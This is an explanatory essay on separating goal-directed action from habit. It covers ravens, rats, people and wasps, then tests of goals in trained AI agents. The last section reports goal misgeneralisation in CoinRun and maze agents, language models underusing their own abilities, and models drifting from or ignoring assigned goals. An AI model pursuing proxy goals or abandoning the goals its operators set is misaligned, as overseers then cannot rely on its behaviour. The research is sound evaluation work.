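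Jays hide food by nature, so a special instinct for caching might explain what they do. Ravens also cache, but they have no natural habit of using tools or trading with people. So Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to get food by putting a stone in a box, and to exchange a bottle cap for food with a human. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes their experiments. The ravens first handled some other objects and learned that these earned nothing. They then had to choose between the useful object and three useless ones, before they could use any of them. They could use their choice 15 minutes later, or 17 hours later in one experiment. In two others, the options also included a small piece of food that they could eat at once. The ravens chose the useful object far more often than the 20% or 25% expected by chance, and Kabadayi and Osvath concluded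 in 2017 that ravens plan flexibly, as great apes do.

Lind showed that a learning model with no ability to imagine the future makes similar choices. The model stores two numbers. One, *v*, is the value of performing an action when the animal meets a particular stimulus, and the other, *w*, is the value of the stimulus itself. After each step, both numbers move toward the value of whatever came next:

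Δ*v* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)
Δ*w* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of the next stimulus, *w*′ is its learned value, and *α* is the speed of learning. Lind set *α* at 0.2 and the value of the good food at 6. If the learned values start at zero and we ignore the small amount the model subtracts for each action, the first time the simulated raven uses the stone and gets food, the box's value rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time it picks up the stone and comes to the box, the stone's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With practice, both values approach 6. The small piece of food is worth 2, so the simulated raven comes to prefer the stone, which looks like self-control.

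Lind simulated 500 animals going through the raven experiments and through an earlier study of orangutans and bonobos, which had to save tools for 1 or 14 hours. The model picked the useful objects well above chance. As in the real studies, the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, because the ravens had more training. The model needed both numbers to do this. With *v* alone, it never learned to take the stone and increasingly took the small piece of food. But the simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones did. And in a test where real apes got food for bringing a tool back without using it, they brought the right one only 2 times out of 16, less often than the model did. Lind also had to guess some of the inputs, such as how much more the ravens valued the good food. The simulation therefore shows only that learned values could explain most of the results.

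In a reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal can't currently sense, in areas where it has no natural predisposition. Lind points out that the model meets this definition, even though it can't compare imagined outcomes. Its choices have consequences 17 hours later, but the length of the wait hardly affects them, because its stored values don't fade. If the box stopped giving rewards, the model would learn this only by trying the box.

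The scrub-jay and raven experiments have opposite weaknesses. The scrub-jays got no reward for hiding food in the right room, so Lind's account of the ravens doesn't easily explain their choices, but a specialised caching instinct might. The ravens had no such instinct for boxes and bottle caps, but they repeatedly got food for the right choice, before and during the tests. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a 2020 review, treats the raven dispute as unresolved but argues that learned associations can't explain everything birds do, such as chicks finding their way round a barrier to something they want without any previous experience. Lind recommends withholding rewards during the test, so that an animal's choices can reflect only what it learned beforehand.

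## Which experiments tell goal pursuit from habit in animals and people?

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have withheld rewards from rats during tests, as Lind recommends for ravens, to find out whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food or out of habit. The pressing looks the same either way, so the experimenter has to change something and see whether the rat's behaviour changes too.

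### Belief and desire

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an animal's action is goal-directed only if it depends on the animal's belief that the action causes a certain outcome and on its current desire for that outcome. *GOALIATH*, a psychological theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. Experimenters can test each criterion separately.

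Contingency degradation tests the belief by breaking the link between an action and its result. In the typical experiment described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenter starts to deliver the same food whether the animal presses or not. The food is as good as before, but pressing no longer makes a difference. If the animal pressed because it believed that pressing brought food, it should now press less. Researchers measure the strength of the link as

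Δ*P* = *P*(outcome | action) − *P*(outcome | no action).

Δ*P* is 0.6 if pressing brings food 60% of the time and food never comes otherwise, but 0 if food comes 60% of the time with or without a press.

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal acts out of desire for the outcome. The experimenter makes the outcome worthless to the animal, for example by letting it eat until it is full, but leaves the link between action and outcome intact. An animal that presses a lever because it wants the food should then press less.

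The omission schedule is a harsher version of contingency degradation in which performing the action cancels the reward. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon on this schedule in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). The bird had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. The pecking died away because food no longer followed the signal. But once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon completed this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had been pecking in order to get food, getting food without pecking should have taught it to hold back, but it led to more pecking instead.

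Heyes and Dickinson were replying to Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who discussed chicks that kept approaching a food bowl even though they usually lost the food by doing so. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks' success rate of about 30% might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching worked. The pigeon's cycles are hard to explain that way, though they don't show what the chicks believed. The Hoarder would act like the chicks if grain moved away whenever the Hoarder came near, since rule 4 only makes it step closer.

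An animal can also fail a test despite having a goal. Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to work for sugar water, then made them thirsty instead. This changed the rats' desire for sugar water, and their behaviour with it, only if they had already had sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Otherwise, they apparently hadn't learned what these are worth to a thirsty rat. Heyes and Dickinson therefore regard their criteria as practical guides, not decisive proofs. They still insist on artificial tests, because evolution makes even mindless behaviour look sensible in the conditions it evolved for.

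### Adams's rats

Christopher Adams, working with Dickinson, developed the standard devaluation experiment. It has three stages:

1. **Training.** A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. **Devaluation.** Without the lever, the rat eats some of the pellets and receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick. It comes to refuse the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections but on separate days, so these rats still like the food.
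3. **Test.** The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. The experimenter counts the presses.

In 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 lever presses rewarded with food pellets with rats that had made 500. After 100 rewarded presses, rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the control group. Pressing had never brought them a pellet they disliked, so they must have combined their knowledge that pressing brings pellets with their separate knowledge that the pellets are bad. After 500 rewarded presses, disliking the pellets made no clear difference to how much the rats pressed. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) explains that a rat acting from habit keeps pressing for food it would reject if offered it.

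The test has to withhold the food because otherwise the rat could learn from it. A rat that pressed out of habit would get a pellet it now dislikes, and after a few of these it would stop, making it hard to distinguish from a goal-directed rat. For example, in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as the control group when no food came, but pressed less once presses delivered food again. The control group is necessary because all rats gradually stop pressing when they get no food.

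Later experiments showed that habit formation depends on more than the number of rewarded presses. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press a lever only while a 30-second tone was on. These rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can be enough to form a habit when the lever works throughout a long session. Pellets became available at random intervals averaging 30 seconds, so about half the tones passed without one. When the researchers arranged for every tone to bring at least one pellet, the rats formed a habit, even though they made the same number of rewarded presses as a group that got pellets in only half the tones.

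Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to their actions when the reward is predictable. But when the signal was the lever sliding into the cage instead of a tone, rats formed habits whether the reward was predictable or not. He also reports that habits weaken in a new setting and that an unexpected reward can make the behaviour goal-directed again, so a habit doesn't erase what the animal knows about the outcome.

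Training with a choice of actions seems to make habits less likely to form. *Training Effects*, a set of lecture notes, describes an experiment by Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) with children aged three and four. Each of two actions played a different video clip. Some children could always choose between the actions, while others had only one available at a time. Both groups performed each action equally often. The researchers then showed the children one clip until they were tired of it. The children who had trained with a choice preferred the action that played the other clip, but the others used both equally. Dickinson's explanation is that someone who responds constantly never finds out what happens without the response, and so loses track of what it achieves. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, a 2025 study, also found that training with several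 outcomes kept behaviour goal-directed over a long period.

Insensitivity to devaluation does not always mean that an animal has had too much training. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats at several stages, from two days of training to about a month. The rats responded to devaluation in the middle of training but not at the beginning or the end. At the beginning, they may not yet have learned which action produced which result. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice's lever pressing became insensitive to devaluation, but their licking and checking for the reward did not. It is therefore more accurate to describe a particular action as goal-directed than the whole animal.

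### Stored values and predictions

Computer scientists have a similar distinction between two ways of learning from rewards. A model-free learner stores a value *Q* for each action and adjusts it after each reward *r*:

*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*),

where *α* is the speed of learning. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and calculates the action's value when it needs it:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*),

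where *U*(*o*) is the present value of outcome *o*. The Planner is model-based, while Lind's simulated ravens are closer to the model-free kind.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates Adams's experiment by giving the food a value of 1 before the poisoning and −1 afterwards. If every press brings a pellet, the model-based rat calculates that pressing is now worth −1 and doesn't press at all. The model-free rat keeps pressing because it has had no new experience of pressing, so its *Q* is still about 1. If the test delivered pellets and *α* were 0.2, its *Q* would fall to 0.60, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18, giving it a reason to stop after four bad pellets.

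*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) tested this link in 90 people recruited online. On each trial, participants chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own "coin-box" 70% of the time and to the other picture's box 30% of the time, and each box had its own chance of containing a coin, which changed over time. Suppose someone chooses the left picture, unexpectedly arrives at the box that usually follows the right one, and finds a coin. A model-free learner will tend to choose left again because that choice was just rewarded, while a model-based learner will tend to switch to right because it is more likely to lead back to the same box. The pattern of choices over 200 trials shows how much each person relied on each kind of learning.

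Participants played for gold coins in one version of the game and for silver in another. The researchers then announced that the container for one type of coin was full, so any more of those coins would be worthless. Every choice cost one cent, so it made sense to stop playing for the worthless coins. As in the rat experiments, the researchers hid the results during the test. People whose earlier choices had been more model-based were better at stopping (*p* = 0.003).

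Gillan and colleagues provide good evidence that model-based learning goes with goal-directed action, but not that habits are model-free learning. If model-free learning were the source of habits, people who relied on it more should have found it harder to stop responding for a devalued outcome. But this reliance had no detectable relationship with sensitivity to devaluation (*p* = 0.945).

Equating model-free learning with habit has two more problems. A purely model-free rat would ignore devaluation after 100 presses as well as after 500, so a model of Adams's results also needs a rule for when one system takes over from the other. A model-free learner also tracks how rewarding an action has been, whereas the traditional idea of a habit is a direct link from a stimulus to a response, with no stored value.

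Brain recordings also cast doubt on the simple picture of a habit. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes rats that learned to run a T-shaped maze. Early in training, neurons in part of the striatum, a brain region involved in habits, were active throughout the run. With practice, their activity concentrated at the beginning and end, as though the run had become a single unit. An animal might therefore choose a routine by predicting its result, then carry it out without reconsidering each step. Smith and Graybiel also argue that brain circuits monitor and control habits as they happen.

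### Attempts to create habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a similar result to Adams's in people. Participants learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one until they no longer wanted it. The 16 people who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but the 15 who had trained for three days kept pressing.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce habits through extra training, carried out between 2011 and 2016:

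- In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group of 36 had two practice trials with each signal, and the other 38 had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students that this wrist was safe, and watched whether they still pressed its pedal.
- The second used the same idea with a loud noise instead of a shock.
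- The third used a "slips-of-action" task, in which people learn responses that earn rewards and then have to hold back when a reward has lost its value.
- The last two repeated the snack experiment.

None of the five experiments found that more training made people less sensitive to devaluation. The researchers had aimed for at least 24 people per group, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as Tricomi's. The failures don't rule out a smaller effect, and 33 practice trials are very few compared with the repetitions behind an everyday habit. Still, *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* overstates the evidence for humans when it describes the effect of long training as repeatedly replicated in both animals and humans.

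Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used the other test, contingency degradation, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. In the first of three experiments, 50 students saw shapes on a screen and could respond to them once per second. During training, a response earned coins 60% of the time and waiting earned nothing, so Δ*P* was 0.6. Over three days, one shape appeared in 24 two-minute blocks and another in six. Then, without warning, waiting began to earn coins 90% of the time, while responding still earned them 60%. This made Δ*P* −0.3, so the best strategy was to do nothing. If extra training creates habits, people should have found it harder to stop responding to the shape they had practised more.

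The table shows the average number of responses per second in all three experiments.

| Experiment | Less practised: training | Less practised: test | More practised: training | More practised: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.40 |

People cut back about equally for both shapes. In the first experiment, the data favoured "no difference" over "a difference" by about seven to one. But the standard deviations in the test were around 0.4, which suggests that some people nearly stopped while others hardly changed. People also disagreed widely about whether responding now produced coins or prevented them. Someone who hasn't noticed the change may keep responding to earn coins, so persistence in this test isn't clear evidence of habit either.

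The experiments may have found no effect because 48 minutes of practice didn't create a habit, or because it did and people overrode it. There is some evidence that people override habits. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people made habitual responses when they had to answer very quickly but responded correctly when they had more time.

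Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also investigated a dispute about the snack experiment. Two other teams had repeated it and found no effect of extra training. Most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they had eaten their fill of, even after one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that more training adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat it immediately, so they might have been saving it for later or trying to do well in the experiment. Some might have stopped eating before they were full.

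The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with money. Participants pressed keys to earn diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same. Fifty-five people trained for one day and 52 for three. They then read that collecting gold would now reduce their earnings, and were tested with no rewards on display. Extra training again made no difference, but this time most people responded in a goal-directed way. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the message, judging by how pleasant they rated gold afterwards. The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two snack studies and found more habit-like behaviour where the devaluation had been less effective.

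This is a convincing reason to check that devaluation worked for each person, not only on average. But it doesn't prove that every apparent habit came from weak devaluation. A careless participant might both misread the message and press without thinking, and the snack and money results come from different studies.

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes an earlier experiment that varied the strength of devaluation more directly. Participants learned which symbols went with red or yellow lemonade and which keys earned each one. Seeing a lemonade's symbol made people press its key more often. The researchers then made one lemonade taste bad. When people had to drink their earnings straight after each round, the bad-tasting lemonade's symbol no longer had this effect. When they could take the lemonade away in bottles, the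 effect disappeared in the first round but came back in the second.

Eder and Dignath also note that a habit can serve a more distant goal. They imagine a man, Tom, who has a beer every evening after work. He might drink it even if it tasted wrong, which would make the drinking habitual with respect to taste, but he may still do it to enjoy his evening. A devaluation test shows only whether an action depends on the outcome that the experimenter devalued. Testing for a more distant goal therefore requires devaluing that goal, as when the family that needed the grain moves away.

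### The goose and the wasp

Some animal behaviour seems too rigid to need tests like these. In 1938, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She hooks her bill over the egg and pulls it toward her, moving her bill from side to side so that the egg doesn't slip away. If someone removes the egg after she has started, she keeps pulling her bill back to the nest.

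However, the sideways movements stop when the egg is gone. The goose's behaviour therefore combines a fixed pull, triggered by the sight of an egg, with steering that depends on feedback from the egg. If an egg is still outside the nest when she finishes an empty pull, she may start again, so the whole routine can be persistent even though each pull continues without the egg. The Hoarder is more flexible in this respect, since it stops walking home as soon as it loses its sack.

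The *Sphex* wasp, the source of the word "sphex-ish", is the more famous example. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket in. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance while the wasp was inside. She brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre did this 40 times, and she never took the cricket straight in. Popular science writers and philosophers, including Dennett, later used the story to show how mindless an apparently intelligent routine can be, and in some versions the wasp would repeat it for ever.

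In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the history of this story and found that people had repeated it with much more confidence than the observations allowed. Fabre had tried the same test on another colony, where the wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Later observers also saw wasps change their behaviour. Most retellings left these results out, and Keijzer thinks the story survived because it was useful in arguments rather than because it was accurate.

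Even 40 inspections wouldn't show that the wasp has no goal. Something might have entered the burrow while she was fetching the cricket, so checking again could be sensible. Fabre had no control group like Adams's, and he didn't vary whether an inspection was useful. "Sphex-ish" is still a convenient word, but the wasp is poor evidence that real animals are so rigid.

A classic maze experiment distinguishes more clearly between repeating a fixed movement and heading for a place. As Smith and Graybiel explain, a rat starts in the south arm of a plus-shaped maze and learns to turn right, into the east arm, for food. The experimenter then starts it from the north arm. The rat turns left into the east arm if it has learned where the food is, or right into the west arm if it has learned the movement. Trained rats often go to the place, but overtrained rats may repeat the turn.

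### What infants expect of a goal-seeker

Human infants seem to use a similar change of situation to judge whether something has a goal. In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues repeatedly showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a wall to reach a large circle. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers showed them two new films without the wall. In one, the small circle went straight to the large one, and in the other it jumped as before, although nothing was in its way.

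The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so they had apparently expected the circle to take the short path once it could. A second group had watched the same jump with the wall out of the way, where there was no reason to jump. These infants showed no such preference, which makes it unlikely that jumping is simply more interesting to watch. A later study by the same researchers found the effect at nine months but not at six.

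Gergely and Csibra explain this as a "teleological stance". The infant interprets an action by relating it to a goal and to the obstacles in the way, and assumes the agent will reach the goal as efficiently as the obstacles allow. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but the infant doesn't need to attribute beliefs or desires to the agent.

The experiment shows what infants expect. It doesn't show that the circle had a goal, because the circle was a drawing whose path was as fixed as the Replayer's. But we can use the same method to test an agent. If we drained the river in the village, the Hoarder would walk four steps straight to the far sack instead of 40 by the bridge. This wouldn't show that it plans, since the rule "step toward the nearest visible grain" also produces the short path.

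## How are trained AI agents tested for goals?

We can read the Hoarder's four rules, but nobody writes rules like these for a trained AI agent. Training adjusts the numbers in a neural network, often billions of them, until the agent's behaviour scores well. Testers usually look for the agent's goal as psychologists do with rats, by changing its situation and watching what it does. They also have to consider other explanations for its behaviour. The agent may fail because it lacks the ability, repeat past behaviour out of something like habit, or be attracted to an object even when the object is useless. A language model may just be following its latest instructions.

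### The coin at the end of the level

The early experiments used small agents that played video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained one on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The levels varied during training, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places.

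The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but seems to pursue something other than what earned it reward. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure with their imaginary maze of red doors. Because the agent could get around the level, poor navigation doesn't explain why it missed the coin, but it may not have recognised a coin in an unusual place.

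Counting how often an agent gets the coin is a poor test of whether it seeks the coin, because the agent often runs into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Another agent in that work, ACE, kept learning in levels with moved coins, without any information about rewards. Where the standard agent got stuck, ACE went back for the coin, which is better evidence of seeking it than picking it up along the way.

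Going right could be the standard agent's goal or only a reflex. Its network has no memory and chooses each move from the current picture. It may have learned something like "press right, and jump if anything is in the way", which would make it much like the Hoarder, or it may treat the end of the level as a destination. Either would produce the same run, because the end is always on the right.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to check whether the agent was heading for it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. So the wall was not its destination, but a rightward reflex explains this result at least as well as a goal does. A second component of the agent, the "critic", estimated how much reward to expect, and its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The two components had learned different substitutes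 for the coin, so a trained agent may not have a single goal.

A maze experiment gives better evidence that an agent is heading for a destination. Researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent still went to the corner. Reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze often means moving away from it at first, so always moving up or right wouldn't have worked. The researchers trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Reaching yellow things and reaching diagonal lines had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards alone didn't determine which goal the agent learned.

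In a third maze, the agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys could be described as an instrumental goal that had become a terminal one, but the agent also sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen, which looks more like attraction to a cue.

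More varied training largely fixes the CoinRun problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent sought the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Rohin Shah and others repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and their agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20%. But a coin-seeking agent may still be following a rule such as "step toward the coin", as the Hoarder does with grain.

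Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, but only in a small grid. When a simulated bot headed for the place where its goal used to be, the calculated probability that it was an agent was 0.9999. For a bot that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a lost ability. But Langosco and colleagues say it quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and they didn't use it to decide whether the CoinRun agent had a goal.

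### Comparing performance with ability

To separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its own abilities:

GD = (E[*R<sub>π</sub>*] − E[*R*<sub>0</sub>]) / (E[*R<sub>c</sub>*] − E[*R*<sub>0</sub>]).

Here *R<sub>π</sub>* is the model's actual score, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the score from choosing at random, *R<sub>c</sub>* is the score from making the best possible use of the model's abilities, and E means the average. A model that fully uses its abilities gets 1, even if it does the task badly, and a model that does no better than chance gets 0.

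Everitt and colleagues used tasks with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

- **Information gathering.** The model builds the highest tower it can from two blocks. It doesn't know their heights, but it can measure each block as often as it likes. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.
- **Cognitive effort.** The model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
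- **Plan and execute.** The model also has to build the two towers, one action at a time. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and there is a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia appears as a distraction.
- **Combined.** The model does all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

To find out what a model can do, the researchers tested it separately on each part of the task. For example, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of towers by adding errors of this size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is *R<sub>c</sub>*.

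A tower of two blocks picked at random from three averages 15 cm, while a tower of the two tallest averages 16.25 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough that it could build towers averaging 16.2 cm, but its towers average only 15.9 cm. Its score is (15.9 − 15)/(16.2 − 15) = 0.75.

Most models failed to use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Having more text to read in the larger task didn't explain the drop in performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to bring it up to its full ability.

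The scores come from an early generation of language-model agents. The researchers queried these models in March and April 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but had to leave them out because those models often invented the environment's replies.

The method rules out incapacity well, as long as a model tries at least as hard on the short tests as on the long task, but it is less effective at ruling out habit. Everitt and colleagues also counted how many times a model measured a single block, as a sign of persistence. They admit that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so the count can't show whether a model that measures a block 50 times is aiming for accuracy or repeating itself out of habit.

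The score also depends on which abilities we count. At the river, the Hoarder brings home two sacks. It can fetch each of the four nearer sacks that the Planner collects, and random moves would collect almost nothing, so its score is about 2/4 = 0.5. We would conclude that it doesn't fully pursue the goal. But the Hoarder can't compare whole trips. If we count that as a missing ability, two sacks is the best it can do, so its score is 1 and we would conclude that it does fully pursue the goal.

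### Rotated grids and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, on grids where it had to find its way to a marked square. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares, and the model could see the whole grid as text. It did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. About 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest.

The researchers then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, flipping them along a diagonal, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. An agent that had only learned to go right, as the CoinRun agent may have, would have done much worse on a reflected grid. This is good evidence against a reflex tied to one direction, though a rule like the Hoarder's would also pass the test.

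In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door, and it reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it toward the key. Some of those moves would have led that way by chance. Fewer than 3% of all its moves were non-optimal, so the effect on its performance was small. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs.

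These results suggest that the model responded to the key as a cue. Arghal and colleagues think the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. It may instead have misunderstood its instructions, which explained what keys and doors do and may have made the key seem important. Either way, fetching the key to open the door isn't clear evidence that the model understood what the key was for, because it sometimes fetched the key when there was no door.

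### Looking for a plan inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to study the model's internal computations. A probe is a small program that learns to predict a fact, such as what is on a particular square, from the numbers a network computes as it processes its input. The probes correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. They usually placed the model and the goal near the right squares, within two steps on average even on the largest grids, but were less accurate for walls. The model therefore seems to contain a rough map of the grid.

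To help separate bad information from the lack of a goal, Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves for the map they had recovered from the model. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. The researchers conclude that many apparent errors come from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid. This may be true, but on an open grid, two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different map. Overall, the model's moves also matched the real grid better than they matched the recovered map.

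The researchers then trained a program to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. The program predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use its early guesses to work out the later ones. After the model had finished reasoning, the best version predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model had reasoned, accuracy on the next move was only 41.5%, but the program predicted longer sequences better than it did after the reasoning. It got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

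This result shows that the model's activity contains information about its future moves, but not that the model has made a plan. The Hoarder's program stores its own position and the positions of the sacks, and someone who had watched it for long enough could use these numbers to predict its next ten steps, even though the program doesn't represent those steps and never looks more than one step ahead. Arghal and colleagues tried to rule out that their program was working out the route by itself. They reasoned that a larger program would be better at this, but larger ones didn't consistently do better. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

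The evidence would be stronger if changing the supposed plan also changed the behaviour. The researchers tried something similar by inserting activity from another run, in which the model or the goal was somewhere else, into the current one. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had worked had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers changed all the layers at once, and only in the part of the text that described the grid or just before the model answered. They conclude that a causal link between what the probes detect and what the model does has not yet been established.

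### Do language models keep the goals they are given?

An agent may pursue a goal at first and then lose it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They gave language models the job of managing a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start, they assigned it one of two goals, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The model then received messages that favoured the other goal, such as worried emails from pension funds, but never an order to switch. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal. If a model puts 80% of its budget into these stocks without the messages and 60% with them, its drift is 0.2.

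All four models drifted to some extent. When the prompt simply told them to maximise profits, their drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift fell sharply when the prompt told them that maximising profits was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions.

However, a model that keeps buying the right stocks may only be copying its earlier purchases, which remain in the text it reads. Arike and colleagues therefore ran another version, in which the model first had to pursue profits as a means of cutting emissions later. When the fund reached a certain size, the model had to switch to cutting emissions and sell its polluting stocks, so it would fail if it only copied its earlier behaviour. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profits, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly even after 64. Most models were better at buying the right stocks than at selling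 the wrong ones.

To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length. The model then drifted much less, so the long gap since the instruction wasn't the main cause. They then kept the messages to the model but replaced its replies with random strings. The more random strings there were, the worse the model did afterwards, as if it were continuing the pattern. Many of the relevant correlations weren't statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call this only suggestive evidence. The effect resembles habit, but it comes from the text the model reads and would disappear if someone deleted that text.

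Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, these newer models hardly drifted over 30 rounds. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and gave them its full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the record also included a change of goals after 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but they kept the old stocks.

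The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Most recovered from GPT-4o mini's mistakes. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Some of the drift in the fund task may have come from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini did much better when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

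These experiments also partly test obedience. In one, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 rounds, changing the goal from profits to emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits. This could be commitment to the old goal, habit, or a failure to notice the change. In another, the system prompt asked for profits and the next user message asked for low emissions. Both GPT-5 models always followed the system prompt, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude model usually followed the user. How a model ranks its instructions is a poor predictor of how well it keeps a goal, since Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more than any model except the GPT-5 models but was among the most likely to inherit drift.

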